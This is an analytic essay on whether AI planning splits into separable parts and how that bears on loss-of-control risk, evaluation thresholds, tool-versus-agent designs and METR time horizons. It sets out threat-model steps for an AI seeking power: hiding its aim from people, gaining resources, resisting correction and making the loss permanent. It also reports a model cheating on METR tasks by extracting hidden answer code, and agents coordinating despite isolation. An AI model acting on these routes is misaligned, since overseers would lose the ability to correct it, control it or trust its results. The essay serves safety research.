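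Carlsmith expects many systems with flawed objectives to take the further step of seeking power, because power helps with almost any objective, an idea called *instrumental convergence*. It applies only if the system is planning towards the flawed objective, power would help, and its world model is good enough to recognise this. Even then, training might have produced a system that never considers plans for gaining power. This gap in option generation would prevent the danger, even though the system's world model would predict that such a plan would work and its evaluation would rate the plan highly. Carlsmith thinks such a gap is possible but calls achieving it "a delicate dance".

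The table breaks the route into steps. Carlsmith doesn't classify these steps by the part of planning they involve, so the entries are inferences from his account. The times are rough estimates.

| Step | Parts it needs most | For how long | How reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on a harmful aim | Evaluation that favours harmful outcomes | Any length of time | Once may be enough |
| See that power would help | World model that covers people and institutions, option generation | Minutes | Once may be enough |
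| Hide the aim from people | World model of what they check, goal maintenance, execution | Days to years | Almost no mistakes |
| Gain money, computers or access | Option generation, execution, monitoring | Hours to months | Low if failures go unnoticed, otherwise high |
| Resist correction | World model of opponents, option generation, monitoring | As long as people keep trying | High, unless many copies are running |
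| Make the loss permanent | Goal maintenance and monitoring, or execution of one irreversible act | Indefinitely, or briefly | High |

Hiding an aim requires far more reliability than some ways of gaining access to computers. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing its aim each day. Its chance of keeping the aim hidden for two years is about 48 percent. Now suppose a system succeeds in 1 percent of its attempts to break into other computers. If failures have no consequences, it has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts. But if 5 percent of failures alert someone who shuts it down, its chance of ever succeeding falls to about 17 percent. The reliability a system needs therefore depends partly on how closely people watch it.

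Some systems might not need to hide their aims. Carlsmith thinks people might knowingly use a risky system because it could cure diseases or because their competitors were using one. A system might also behave well in every situation its developers tested and start seeking power only in a new one.

Goal maintenance may be easier on this route than the experiments on goal drift suggest. The agents in those experiments got their goal from instructions in their context. If training had instead given a model a harmful aim, the model might start every new conversation with that aim. Drifting from assigned goals would then be weak evidence that the model would lose the aim it got from training.

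How long a plan would have to last also varies. Carlsmith considers systems with long-term objectives the most dangerous, because they have more reason to make temporary sacrifices, such as behaving well until people trust them. But he adds that a very capable system could do a lot of harm quickly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes a definition of loss of control that includes cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A system that copied itself onto an unknown number of computers might make regaining control extremely costly within hours, but to make it impossible, the system might have to outwit people for years.

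Carlsmith expects some AI systems' attempts to gain power to fail because people notice and intervene, perhaps with help from other AI systems. This is partly why he gives the fifth premise a probability of only 40 percent. But no single system has to complete every step, because he counts the power that all power-seeking systems gain together.

Some routes to a loss of control require much less planning by AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes routes in which people deliberately release highly agentic systems, or AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. A low score for planning would give little reason to think either is unlikely.

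### Do threat models treat planning as one dial?

One could object that arguments like Carlsmith's treat planning as a single quantity, so that any system becomes dangerous once it has enough of it. Carlsmith's first premise does treat agentic planning as something a system either has or lacks, but this is harmless because the premise concerns systems that meet every part of the definition.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) contains an influential early list of nine dangerous capabilities. One is "long-horizon planning", but its description has several parts. A model with this capability can make plans with many interdependent steps, which requires option generation. It can "sensibly adapt its plans in light of unexpected obstacles or adversaries", which requires monitoring. It can also plan in unfamiliar settings without much trial and error,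 which requires a good world model.

Other parts of planning appear elsewhere in the list. The entry for deception includes predicting how a lie will affect someone and keeping track of what to withhold. The entry for cyber-offence includes staying focused on an objective. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest cases to combine several capabilities, and they note that users, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a missing one. They do not place models on a single scale, but they leave open how to classify a model that fits only half of the planning entry.

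The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is less detailed about planning. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) lists 14 capabilities that could be sources of risk. One is "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising", which combines predicting the future with deciding what to do about it. Operating autonomously, using tools and evading human oversight are separate entries. A model's tendencies, such as power-seeking, are in a different list from its capabilities.

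It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it gives for this include self-replication and deception, but not planning. Having a single entry for planning does little harm in a list that prompts developers to look for risks. It would do more harm if developers could use one low planning score to dismiss a risk.

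Inside Privacy, a legal blog, reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists evading oversight and executing long-term plans as separate abilities that could lead to a loss of control. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the report also describes loss of control as more likely if AI systems have goals that conflict with what developers, users or society intend. The report therefore distinguishes a system's abilities from its goals.

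In February 2026 the report concluded that "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks", a judgement that doesn't cover models released since. Developers can add some of the missing capabilities, such as memory for pending tasks, without training a new model, so it matters which ones are missing.

The proposal closest to the objection comes from Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*. They argue that long-term planning agents (LTPAs) have an incentive to deceive people and resist human control. Their central recommendation is that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs". They would also strictly control the resources needed to build these agents and require developers to report on them.

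Cohen and colleagues place a whole class of agents on one scale when they call them "sufficiently capable". They do this because they think tests are unlikely to reveal dangerous tendencies in a capable agent, which might behave well because it is being tested. Such an agent might also hide how good it is at each part of planning, so testing the parts separately would not solve the problem.

Some evaluators don't use a planning score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes separate tests for abilities that a model would need to evade control, including self-replication and "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test). The Singapore Consensus similarly recommends tracking specific precursors of loss of control, such as resisting shutdown, along with how often and why systems use such abilities.

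The objection is therefore largely wrong about these texts. It is a stronger objection to using one overall score to decide whether a system is safe. But it is hard to list the parts of planning a threat requires when people disagree about what the threat is. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no adequate basis for a common, clear definition of loss of control in research on AI or in other safety-critical industries. California's Senate Bill 53 nevertheless requires developers to identify and report loss-of-control incidents.

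### False reassurance and false alarms

A single score can give false reassurance when one weak part of planning hides several strong ones. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent hacking exercises that each take 100 steps. The agent predicts well and finds good attacks, but it makes a mistake on 2 percent of steps and never notices. It completes only 13 percent of the exercises, and the evaluator concludes it is a poor planner. Someone then adds a program that catches and repairs nine in ten of the agent's mistakes, and the agent completes 82 percent.

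Similar additions, such as a separate store of intentions or a vote on each move, already help models with harmless tasks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore recommends assessing abilities such as sustained planning together with a system's available tools and permissions. It warns that a small improvement on a general benchmark can have large consequences in a particular setting.

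Some weaknesses are harder to repair than others. Ordinary software can store a goal or track which steps are done, but it can't easily supply knowledge of how a company's staff would respond to a break-in. A low score is therefore more reassuring if it comes from a poor understanding of how people behave than if it comes from losing track of goals or steps.

The opposite mistake is a false alarm, a high score that comes from an ability the threat doesn't require. MAKER, the voting system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, made more than a million consecutive moves without an error. *Position* (2025) argues that AI agents should be regulated based on their sequences of autonomous actions. If regulators measured these by counting steps, MAKER would look extremely dangerous. But its designers had already divided the task into single moves, so its perfect score is no evidence that it could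 notice that power would help it, or find a way around someone trying to stop it.

### The case for one threshold

Regulators might accept some false alarms in return for a rule they can enforce. With a single threshold, they have to justify only one cutoff, and a developer cannot avoid the rule by arguing that its model lacks one part of planning. The EU Code endorses the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess. If the parts of planning improve together, a model will also usually cross a cautious threshold before all the dangerous parts are strong.

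How well this works depends on how closely the parts are related. The table gives the chance that a model with an average score on a general test is still at least one standard deviation above average on a particular dangerous ability, assuming that both sets of scores follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between the general test and the dangerous ability | Chance that an average model is strong at the dangerous ability |
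|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 0.73 | 7% |
| 0.95 | 0.07% |

The middle row uses the median correlation that Epoch AI found between benchmarks. At that correlation, about one in 14 average models would have the strong ability, so regulators would need to set the threshold well below the level that worried them. The calculation also describes models as their developers released them, so it is of little use for predicting what happens when someone later repairs one model's weakest part.

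The AI Act shows how a single threshold can become outdated. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned in 2025 that, by some estimates, hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years, and suggested that the Commission explore thresholds based partly on capabilities. A training threshold can also miss dangerous systems, because adding a memory store or an error-checker to a finished model doesn't change the amount of computation used in training.

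The Code also contains a fairly simple rule that doesn't let weakness in one ability offset strength in another. A developer can avoid some duties if its model is at least as safe as a reference model whose risks are acceptable. Among other conditions, the new model must not score higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. An agent that became much better at recovering from errors would fail this condition even if its search had become worse, but only if one of the benchmarks measures recovery.

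## Whether one part of planning is dangerous without the rest

If the parts of planning are separable, developers might make an AI system safer by leaving one out. For example, they could build a system that writes plans for people to read but can't execute them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, debated this idea with Eliezer Yudkowsky in an online chat in September 2021. Ngo described a planner that takes a situation and a goal and returns a plan. Yudkowsky replied that it might be less dangerous than an agent but would still be dangerous. They were discussing systems that could plan better than any person, not the language models of the time.

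### Yudkowsky's case: the search is the danger

Yudkowsky describes planning much as the formal picture does, as a search through possible outputs for one whose predicted result scores highly. The search is the same whether the system then prints the plan or carries it out. Yudkowsky's argument, together with Soares's summary of it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Only a powerful search can find a plan for a very hard goal.
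2. A plan that works in many circumstances has to overcome obstacles, which can include people who try to stop it.
3. A system that can find such plans in one field will probably be able to find them in others, such as manipulating people.
4. Someone can easily turn the planner into an agent by connecting its output to something that acts.

If all of this is true, leaving out execution makes little difference.

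A plan can do harm even if the system that wrote it never acts. Suppose a hospital asks a planning system how to cut its waiting times. The hospital could hire more nurses, or it could make registration so difficult that fewer patients join the queue. If the system scores plans by the recorded wait, it may recommend making registration harder, and patients will be harmed if the hospital takes that advice.

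Harder goals could make a search more likely to return a harmful plan. For example, a search might consider 1,000 harmless plans and ten harmful ones. If 900 of the harmless plans and all ten harmful ones would reach an easy goal, a plan chosen at random from those that succeed has about a 1 percent chance of being harmful. If only one harmless plan and five harmful ones would reach a hard goal, the chance is about 83 percent. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* also attributes the problem to the difficulty of the search, both for agents and for systems that only output plans.

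But the numbers in this example are invented, and they assume that harmful plans are better at reaching hard goals. That may be true for winning an election but not for proving a theorem. Soares expects it because a plan robust enough to keep working through most surprises will tend to keep working when people interfere too. He compares such a plan to a laser that refocuses itself in fog. People would want the laser to correct for the fog but not for an operator who switches it off, a combination he considers unnatural.

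Whether the skill carries over to other fields is less certain. MuZero searches well in Go, but its world model covers only the board, so its search isn't dangerous. Yudkowsky accepts that AI systems can beat people at many tasks without being able to search generally enough to try to take over the world. He also thinks that a system could in principle design molecular machines without understanding people. But he doesn't expect developers to find a design for such a system first, and he compares building one to building a car that can drive only if its paint is red.

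His evidence is that people can design cars without having evolved a brain area for it, and that GPT-3 generalised more than he had expected from such a simple design. These examples show that different tasks can rely on the same mechanisms, but they don't show that designing molecular machines and manipulating people rely on the same ones.

Each man suspected that ignorance was distorting the other's estimate. Yudkowsky argued that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will overestimate how separate they are. Ngo replied that people who don't know how abilities work will lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens too, since someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume any thinking being could both see and hear.

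The evidence from brain injury and modular planners addresses only part of this dispute. It shows that making a plan can be separate from following it, and that proposing moves can be separate from checking them. Yudkowsky's claim is about whether one part, search, works across different subjects. It could do so even in a planner with six separable parts, since each part might work equally well on molecules and on people.

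Yudkowsky says that turning a planner into an agent is "only one line of outer shell command away". One line would not make the agent reliable, because models often fail to carry out even a correct plan. But the line would be easy to add, and many people might have the chance. If 1,000 organisations have a copy of the planner, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance this year of connecting it to something that acts, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent.

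### Ngo's case: pursuing a goal is a further step

Ngo divides what Yudkowsky calls consequentialism into two parts, the skill to solve problems and the use of that skill to choose actions that achieve goals. A planner needs only the skill to work out what would succeed in an imaginary situation, but a system that chooses its words to bring something about also uses that skill to pursue a goal.

In the notation of the formal picture, the two kinds of system give different scores to the same plan, π:

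- An answering system scores π by V(γ(s, someone carries out π)).
- An influencing system scores π by V(γ(s, someone reads π)).

Suppose an engineer asks for a bridge design, and the best one has a 10 percent chance of going over budget. An answering system gains nothing by leaving this risk out, but an influencing system that favours approval will omit it if that makes the engineer more likely to say yes. The influencing system is effectively an agent because it acts through the text it produces.

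Developers who try to build an answering system might get an influencing one instead. If they train a planner on people's ratings of its plans, they reward whatever earns high ratings, which may include hiding a risk. Ngo acknowledged this problem. Yudkowsky added that training on imaginary problems might not produce a system whose goals concern only imaginary problems. He also said that even a true answering system becomes dangerous when someone gives it the real world as its problem.

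Researchers could test for the difference by giving a planner the same problem twice, labelled once as an exercise that nobody will read and once as a real request. An answering system should give the same plan both times. A sufficiently capable influencing system might recognize the test, so a pass would be weaker evidence than a failure.

EVR is a loose human parallel. He gave sensible answers to hypothetical questions about money but made disastrous decisions with his own. His case suggests that a person can keep a skill but lose much of the ability to apply it. It doesn't show that training can separate the two in a machine.

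Ngo's argument does not require the two ingredients to be completely separate. He asked whether developers could train a planner to spend 99 percent of its effort on the problem and 1 percent on handling the people involved, perhaps by letting it output only short, general plans. Yudkowsky answered that 1 percent of a very capable system's thought would be enough to work out how to kill its operators.

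Much of the remaining disagreement is about how capable a system must be to be useful. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a later write-up, Ngo predicted that AI would surpass people at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science while still falling well short of full generality. Yudkowsky commented that he could easily imagine an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, before any catastrophe. Progress in mathematics therefore can't show which of them is right. Long projects in the physical world would be a better test, because Yudkowsky expects them to require the dangerous kind of search.

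### The earlier dispute over tool AI

Ngo's planner resembles a proposal Holden Karnofsky made in 2012, when he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He criticised the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, for neglecting the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but does not try to maximise anything.

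In Karnofsky's account, an agent AI and a tool AI both calculate which action would score highest. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it with an explanation. He saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive anyone, and thought a very capable one could be extraordinarily useful.

Yudkowsky replied that this design hid several unsolved problems. The tool would need to understand what the user wanted (evaluation), predict consequences (a world model) and search for good plans (option generation). It would also have to explain its answer, which is not one of the six parts. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, nobody could confirm that the protein would work by reading the sequence.

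A developer might respond by rewarding the tool for making users understand. The tool would then choose explanations by their effect on users' beliefs, which moves it from answering users towards influencing them. This is a serious objection to relying on human approval, though it is weaker where people can easily check a plan, as they can check a mathematical proof with a computer.

The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, argues that even safe tools would lose out to agents. One reason is speed. If human review takes up a fraction h of the time a decision needs, then speeding up everything else can make the process at most

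1 / h

times as fast. A trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. Branwen also describes chess tournaments in which people played with computer help. The human players at first chose most of the moves, but as the programs improved, more and more games turned on human mistakes, including misclicks.

Branwen's other reason is that agents should be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Agents can also choose which data to collect and how long to think. Branwen cites statistical results in which choosing each observation based on earlier ones gives better estimates than following a fixed plan.

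This is good evidence that a system predicts better when it has some control over its own learning. But choosing which observation to collect next is very different from pursuing an outcome in the world, and a developer could allow the first and forbid the second. The argument about speed seems stronger because it depends only on competition and impatient users.

Karnofsky changed his mind about the risks of AI, though he did not explicitly revise his view of tools. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), a post for Open Philanthropy, he wrote that he had assumed experts had strong reasons not to worry, and that the tool-agent distinction seemed a likely one. After getting to know the field, he no longer believed they had such reasons.

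### Dividing the work among several systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) objects to picturing advanced AI as a single mind that pursues goals, an idea he traces to idealised models of human decision makers. He proposes instead a large collection of AI services that each perform particular tasks. A city that wanted flood defences could have several systems propose designs and others search for flaws. Officials would choose a design, and separate systems would order materials and control the machinery.

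The safety argument is that no single system proposes, approves and carries out a plan, so a harmful design would have to get past the critics as well as the officials. If each of three critics misses 10 percent of harmful designs and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 1 in 1,000. That rises to 1 in 10 if they all miss the same designs.

The main objection is that the critics may fail together, by accident or by colluding. Drexler proposes making the systems differ in design and knowledge and restricting communication between them. The restrictions may be hard to enforce. METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had coordinated through a shared message board.

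A collection of services can also pursue a goal that no single service has, as Carlsmith's automated chief executive does. Drexler's design therefore depends on people continuing to choose the goals and inspect the plans, so Branwen's point about delay applies here too.

### Predicting without acting

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose leaving out more of planning in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. One component would generate theories that fit the data. The other would answer questions by combining the theories' predictions, weighted by how probable each theory is:

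P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

For example, if a theory with a probability of 0.7 gives a drug a 90 percent chance of working, and a rival theory with a probability of 0.3 gives it a 20 percent chance, the system would answer 69 percent. Including the rival theory makes the system less likely to be overconfident.

The safety argument is that such a system would not have the goal of making any particular prediction come true. Developers would not train it to please people or to imitate them, so it would have no reason to mislead. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the predicted probability of harm is too high.

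An objection to the proposal is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A short program could list ten possible actions, have the predictor do the hard part of estimating how likely each is to achieve a goal, carry out the best one and repeat. The proposal therefore protects against a system that develops harmful aims of its own, but much less against a person who uses the predictor for harmful ends.

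Predictions can also change what they predict. Branwen notes that navigation apps alter traffic because drivers follow their routes. A predictor that learned to favour self-fulfilling forecasts would be influencing the world, so its developers would have to prevent training from rewarding this.

It is also unclear how much science a system can do without acting. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky accepted that an AI that only interpreted data people had collected might be less dangerous than one that did active science. But scientists also have to choose experiments, which means searching for actions that would distinguish between theories. Scientist AI could suggest experiments for people to run, but those suggestions would be plans.

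A system used as a guardrail would need to assess whole sequences of actions. Suppose it blocks any action with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, and an agent takes 10,000 actions that each have a 1 in 2,000 chance. The guardrail would allow every action, but if the risks were independent, the chance of at least one harm would be over 99 percent.

### What each part adds to the risk

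These proposals leave out different parts of planning, so the safety of each depends on what the remaining parts can do. The table separates arguments about dangerous tasks from the evidence, which comes mostly from harmless tasks.

| Part | By itself | Combined with the others | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Can inform a person with harmful aims | Predicts how people will respond | Mostly argument, plus a proof that general agents need one |
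| Option generation | Can give someone a dangerous idea | Finds ways around safeguards | Argument, plus evidence that lookahead improves choices |
| Evaluation | Little | Decides whether the search favours harmful plans | Argument |
| Goal maintenance | Little | Keeps a harmful plan going through delays | Argument, plus evidence that a memory store helps with deferred tasks |
| Execution | Can cause accidents, such as deleting the only copy of a file | Turns a plan into real effects | Evidence of accidents, and of voting making long tasks reliable |
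| Monitoring | Little, and it can prevent accidents | Recovers when people block the plan | Argument, plus evidence that outside checkers improve results |

The entries for world models and option generation are the most worrying in the middle column, because a person can supply everything else. Someone who already wants to attack a power station and can carry out instructions may lack only a good plan. A plan-only system would provide one even if it had no aims of its own.

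### Parts supplied from outside

The goal is the easiest part of planning to supply, because a person can type it in a sentence. Memory is nearly as easy. Ngo imagined an AI that could run experiments for a few days but lost track of what it was doing after a week, because nobody had trained it to remember for longer. Engineers have since built systems that store pending intentions, which make up for some of this weakness in small models.

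Limits on memory may also fail even if no one adds a component. Yudkowsky recalled that the language model Transformer-XL, trained with an attention window of about 380 tokens, could later use about 4,000. He also warned that a system could get around a short memory if traces of earlier events survived in anything it could still read.

Execution is easy to improve when software can break a task into small steps, as MAKER did with the Tower of Hanoi. Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2021 discussions, commented on Ngo's write-up that lowering the error rate per step could have a much more than proportional effect on work such as programming, strategy and persuasion. Monitoring is easy where a test reveals mistakes, but the leading models that Rahman and colleagues tested rarely found the first mistake in a long software run. A person can do some of this checking instead.

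Evaluating a plan takes more resources when success is hard to measure. A program can check whether a database query returned the right rows, but not whether a plan for deceiving a company's staff is likely to work. Judging that requires a good model of people, which developers get by training large models on enormous amounts of data.

However, using another system's version of a part can cost much less than building it. Someone whose agent understands people poorly could have it send questions to a stronger language model, much as Mondal and colleagues' planner relied on GPT-4 for every prediction. Leaving a world model out of one system therefore offers little protection if another system will answer its questions. The company that runs the stronger model could refuse to answer, but it might see only ordinary questions about how a receptionist would respond to a phone call.

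## Measuring planning with one score or several

Whether a person can make up for an AI system's weaknesses in planning depends on what those weaknesses are. The best-known measure of how well AI agents handle long tasks, METR's time horizon, is a single number that doesn't show where an agent is weak.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and a program can score the results. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

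ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person, in minutes. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero. If α is 4.8 and β is 0.6, log₂(t) is 8 at that point, so the horizon is 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 52 minutes.

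The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them at once.

The measure is a composite because a task can require all six parts of planning, and a failure in any of them counts the same. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They attribute its growth mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. So improvements in execution, monitoring and planning in the narrow sense can all raise the score, as can a better scaffold.

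Two tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that it always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Bad luck can't easily explain why an agent fails the same task every time. The agent may lack a piece of knowledge or one of the parts of planning, but the horizon doesn't show which.

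### The latest values

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons in METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column is a prediction from a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord, explained below.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon under Ord's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 114 minutes |
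| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 232 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 124 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 110 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 186 minutes | 336 minutes |

The highest values are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

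Cheating adds a different kind of uncertainty. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated its 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
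|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest may be too low, because the model might have solved some tasks if it hadn't cheated. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks. The highest figure is closer to measuring what the model can achieve by any means, including getting around the test. Finding ways around the test may take skill at generating options, but it doesn't show that the model could have done the assigned work.

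METR published a further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

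### What a longer horizon means

Equal steps on the time scale may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models and estimated how hard each task was for them. Difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. So going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Among tasks longer than those in the current set, difficulty might level off again or rise steeply.

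Nguyen and Fithian also found that their estimates of each model's general ability, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's horizons. These horizons may therefore work better as a ranking of general ability on software tasks than as literal lengths of time.

Horizons on ordinary work can be far shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He used data the companies published about their own staff's use of AI, and adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Some of this gap comes from whose work is timed, because an expert who knows the field can be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. Even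 a tenfold correction would leave a three- or fourfold gap.

An average also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing software to run finished models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. These scores are divided by kind of job, not by part of planning, so they don't show why an agent failed. An agent that failed at writing the software could have designed it badly, made mistakes in the code or missed a bug.

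### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, measured in human working time. This is the step-accuracy calculation with minutes in place of steps. The chance of completing a task of length t is

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive material. An agent with a horizon of one hour has a 50 percent chance of completing a one-hour task, 25 percent for two hours and about 6 percent for four.

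The 80% horizon should then be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which gives a predicted 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured one was 15 minutes, which is close given how noisy the data were.

Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. People, by contrast, succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20 percent of the time at 12 hours. A constant chance of failure would have given them about 6 percent at 12 hours. People may be better than agents at correcting mistakes. But the graph also combined people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant chance of failure.

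Later data fit less well. All six models in the table of horizons have shorter 80% horizons than Ord's model predicts, from 10 to 23 percent of their 50% horizons instead of 32 percent. Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve:

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the time scale. If k is 1, the chance of failure per minute is constant, and if k is below 1, that chance appears to fall as the task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports k values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If k is 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon is 15 percent as long as the 50% horizon. That ratio is in the middle of the observed range.

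### Why the curve can't show what happens within a task

The falling failure rate may come from differences between tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the rest, and its chance of failing per minute stays constant during each task. It will succeed on 71 percent of one-hour tasks and 25 percent of eight-hour tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, a 71 percent success rate at one hour would imply only 6 percent at eight hours. Most of the long tasks the agent completes are the easier ones, so it seems to fail less often per minute as tasks get longer.

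Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve like METR's cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. When the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for all six models, the curve is compatible with a rising, constant or falling rate.

Comparing two runs of a one-hour task with one run of a two-hour task can show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice on the short task is as likely as succeeding once on the long one, about 55 percent in the example. Two short successes are more likely than one long success if the rate rises during a task, and less likely if it falls.

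Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. For five leading models in METR's original set of tasks, the results pointed to a rising rate. In the newer set, the evidence for a rising rate disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The conclusion also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued for longer, and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. METR's data can't verify either assumption.

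Sinha and colleagues lengthened a single task, so their experiments are better evidence about what happens as an agent works. Zhao similarly recommends having agents attempt the same task repeatedly at several lengths, with researchers inserting errors along the way.

### Two systems with the same score

Suppose system A devises a valid plan for 90 percent of tasks but carries out only 50 percent of its valid plans correctly. System B devises a valid plan for only 50 percent of tasks but carries out 90 percent of those plans correctly. Both complete 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 percent of the tasks, so their overall scores don't show this difference.

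| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Devises a valid plan | 90% | 50% |
| Carries out a valid plan | 50% | 90% |
| Completes the whole task | 45% | 45% |
| Completes it when given a correct plan | 50% | 90% |
| Completes it when software carries out its plan | 90% | 50% |

Being given a correct plan hardly helps A but doubles B's success rate. Reliable software for carrying out plans has the opposite effect. Assessing how dangerous either system could become requires the last two rows as well as the overall score.

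The calculation assumes that success at planning and success at execution are independent, that a system carries out someone else's plan as well as its own, and that an invalid plan never succeeds. The independence assumption could easily be wrong. If B finds valid plans only for the easier half of the tasks, its 90 percent success at execution may not hold for the harder half. If it could carry out only 30 percent of plans for the harder tasks, giving it correct plans would raise its overall score to 60 percent, not 90.

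### Predicting the whole from its parts

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea, Bellot and colleagues (2025) gave models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks that involve gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan. They also tested the necessary skills in separate subtasks and used the results to calculate how well each model would do on the full task if it used those skills fully. If a model does worse than this, they treat the shortfall as a sign of weak goal-directedness, meaning that the model did not fully use its abilities to pursue the goal.

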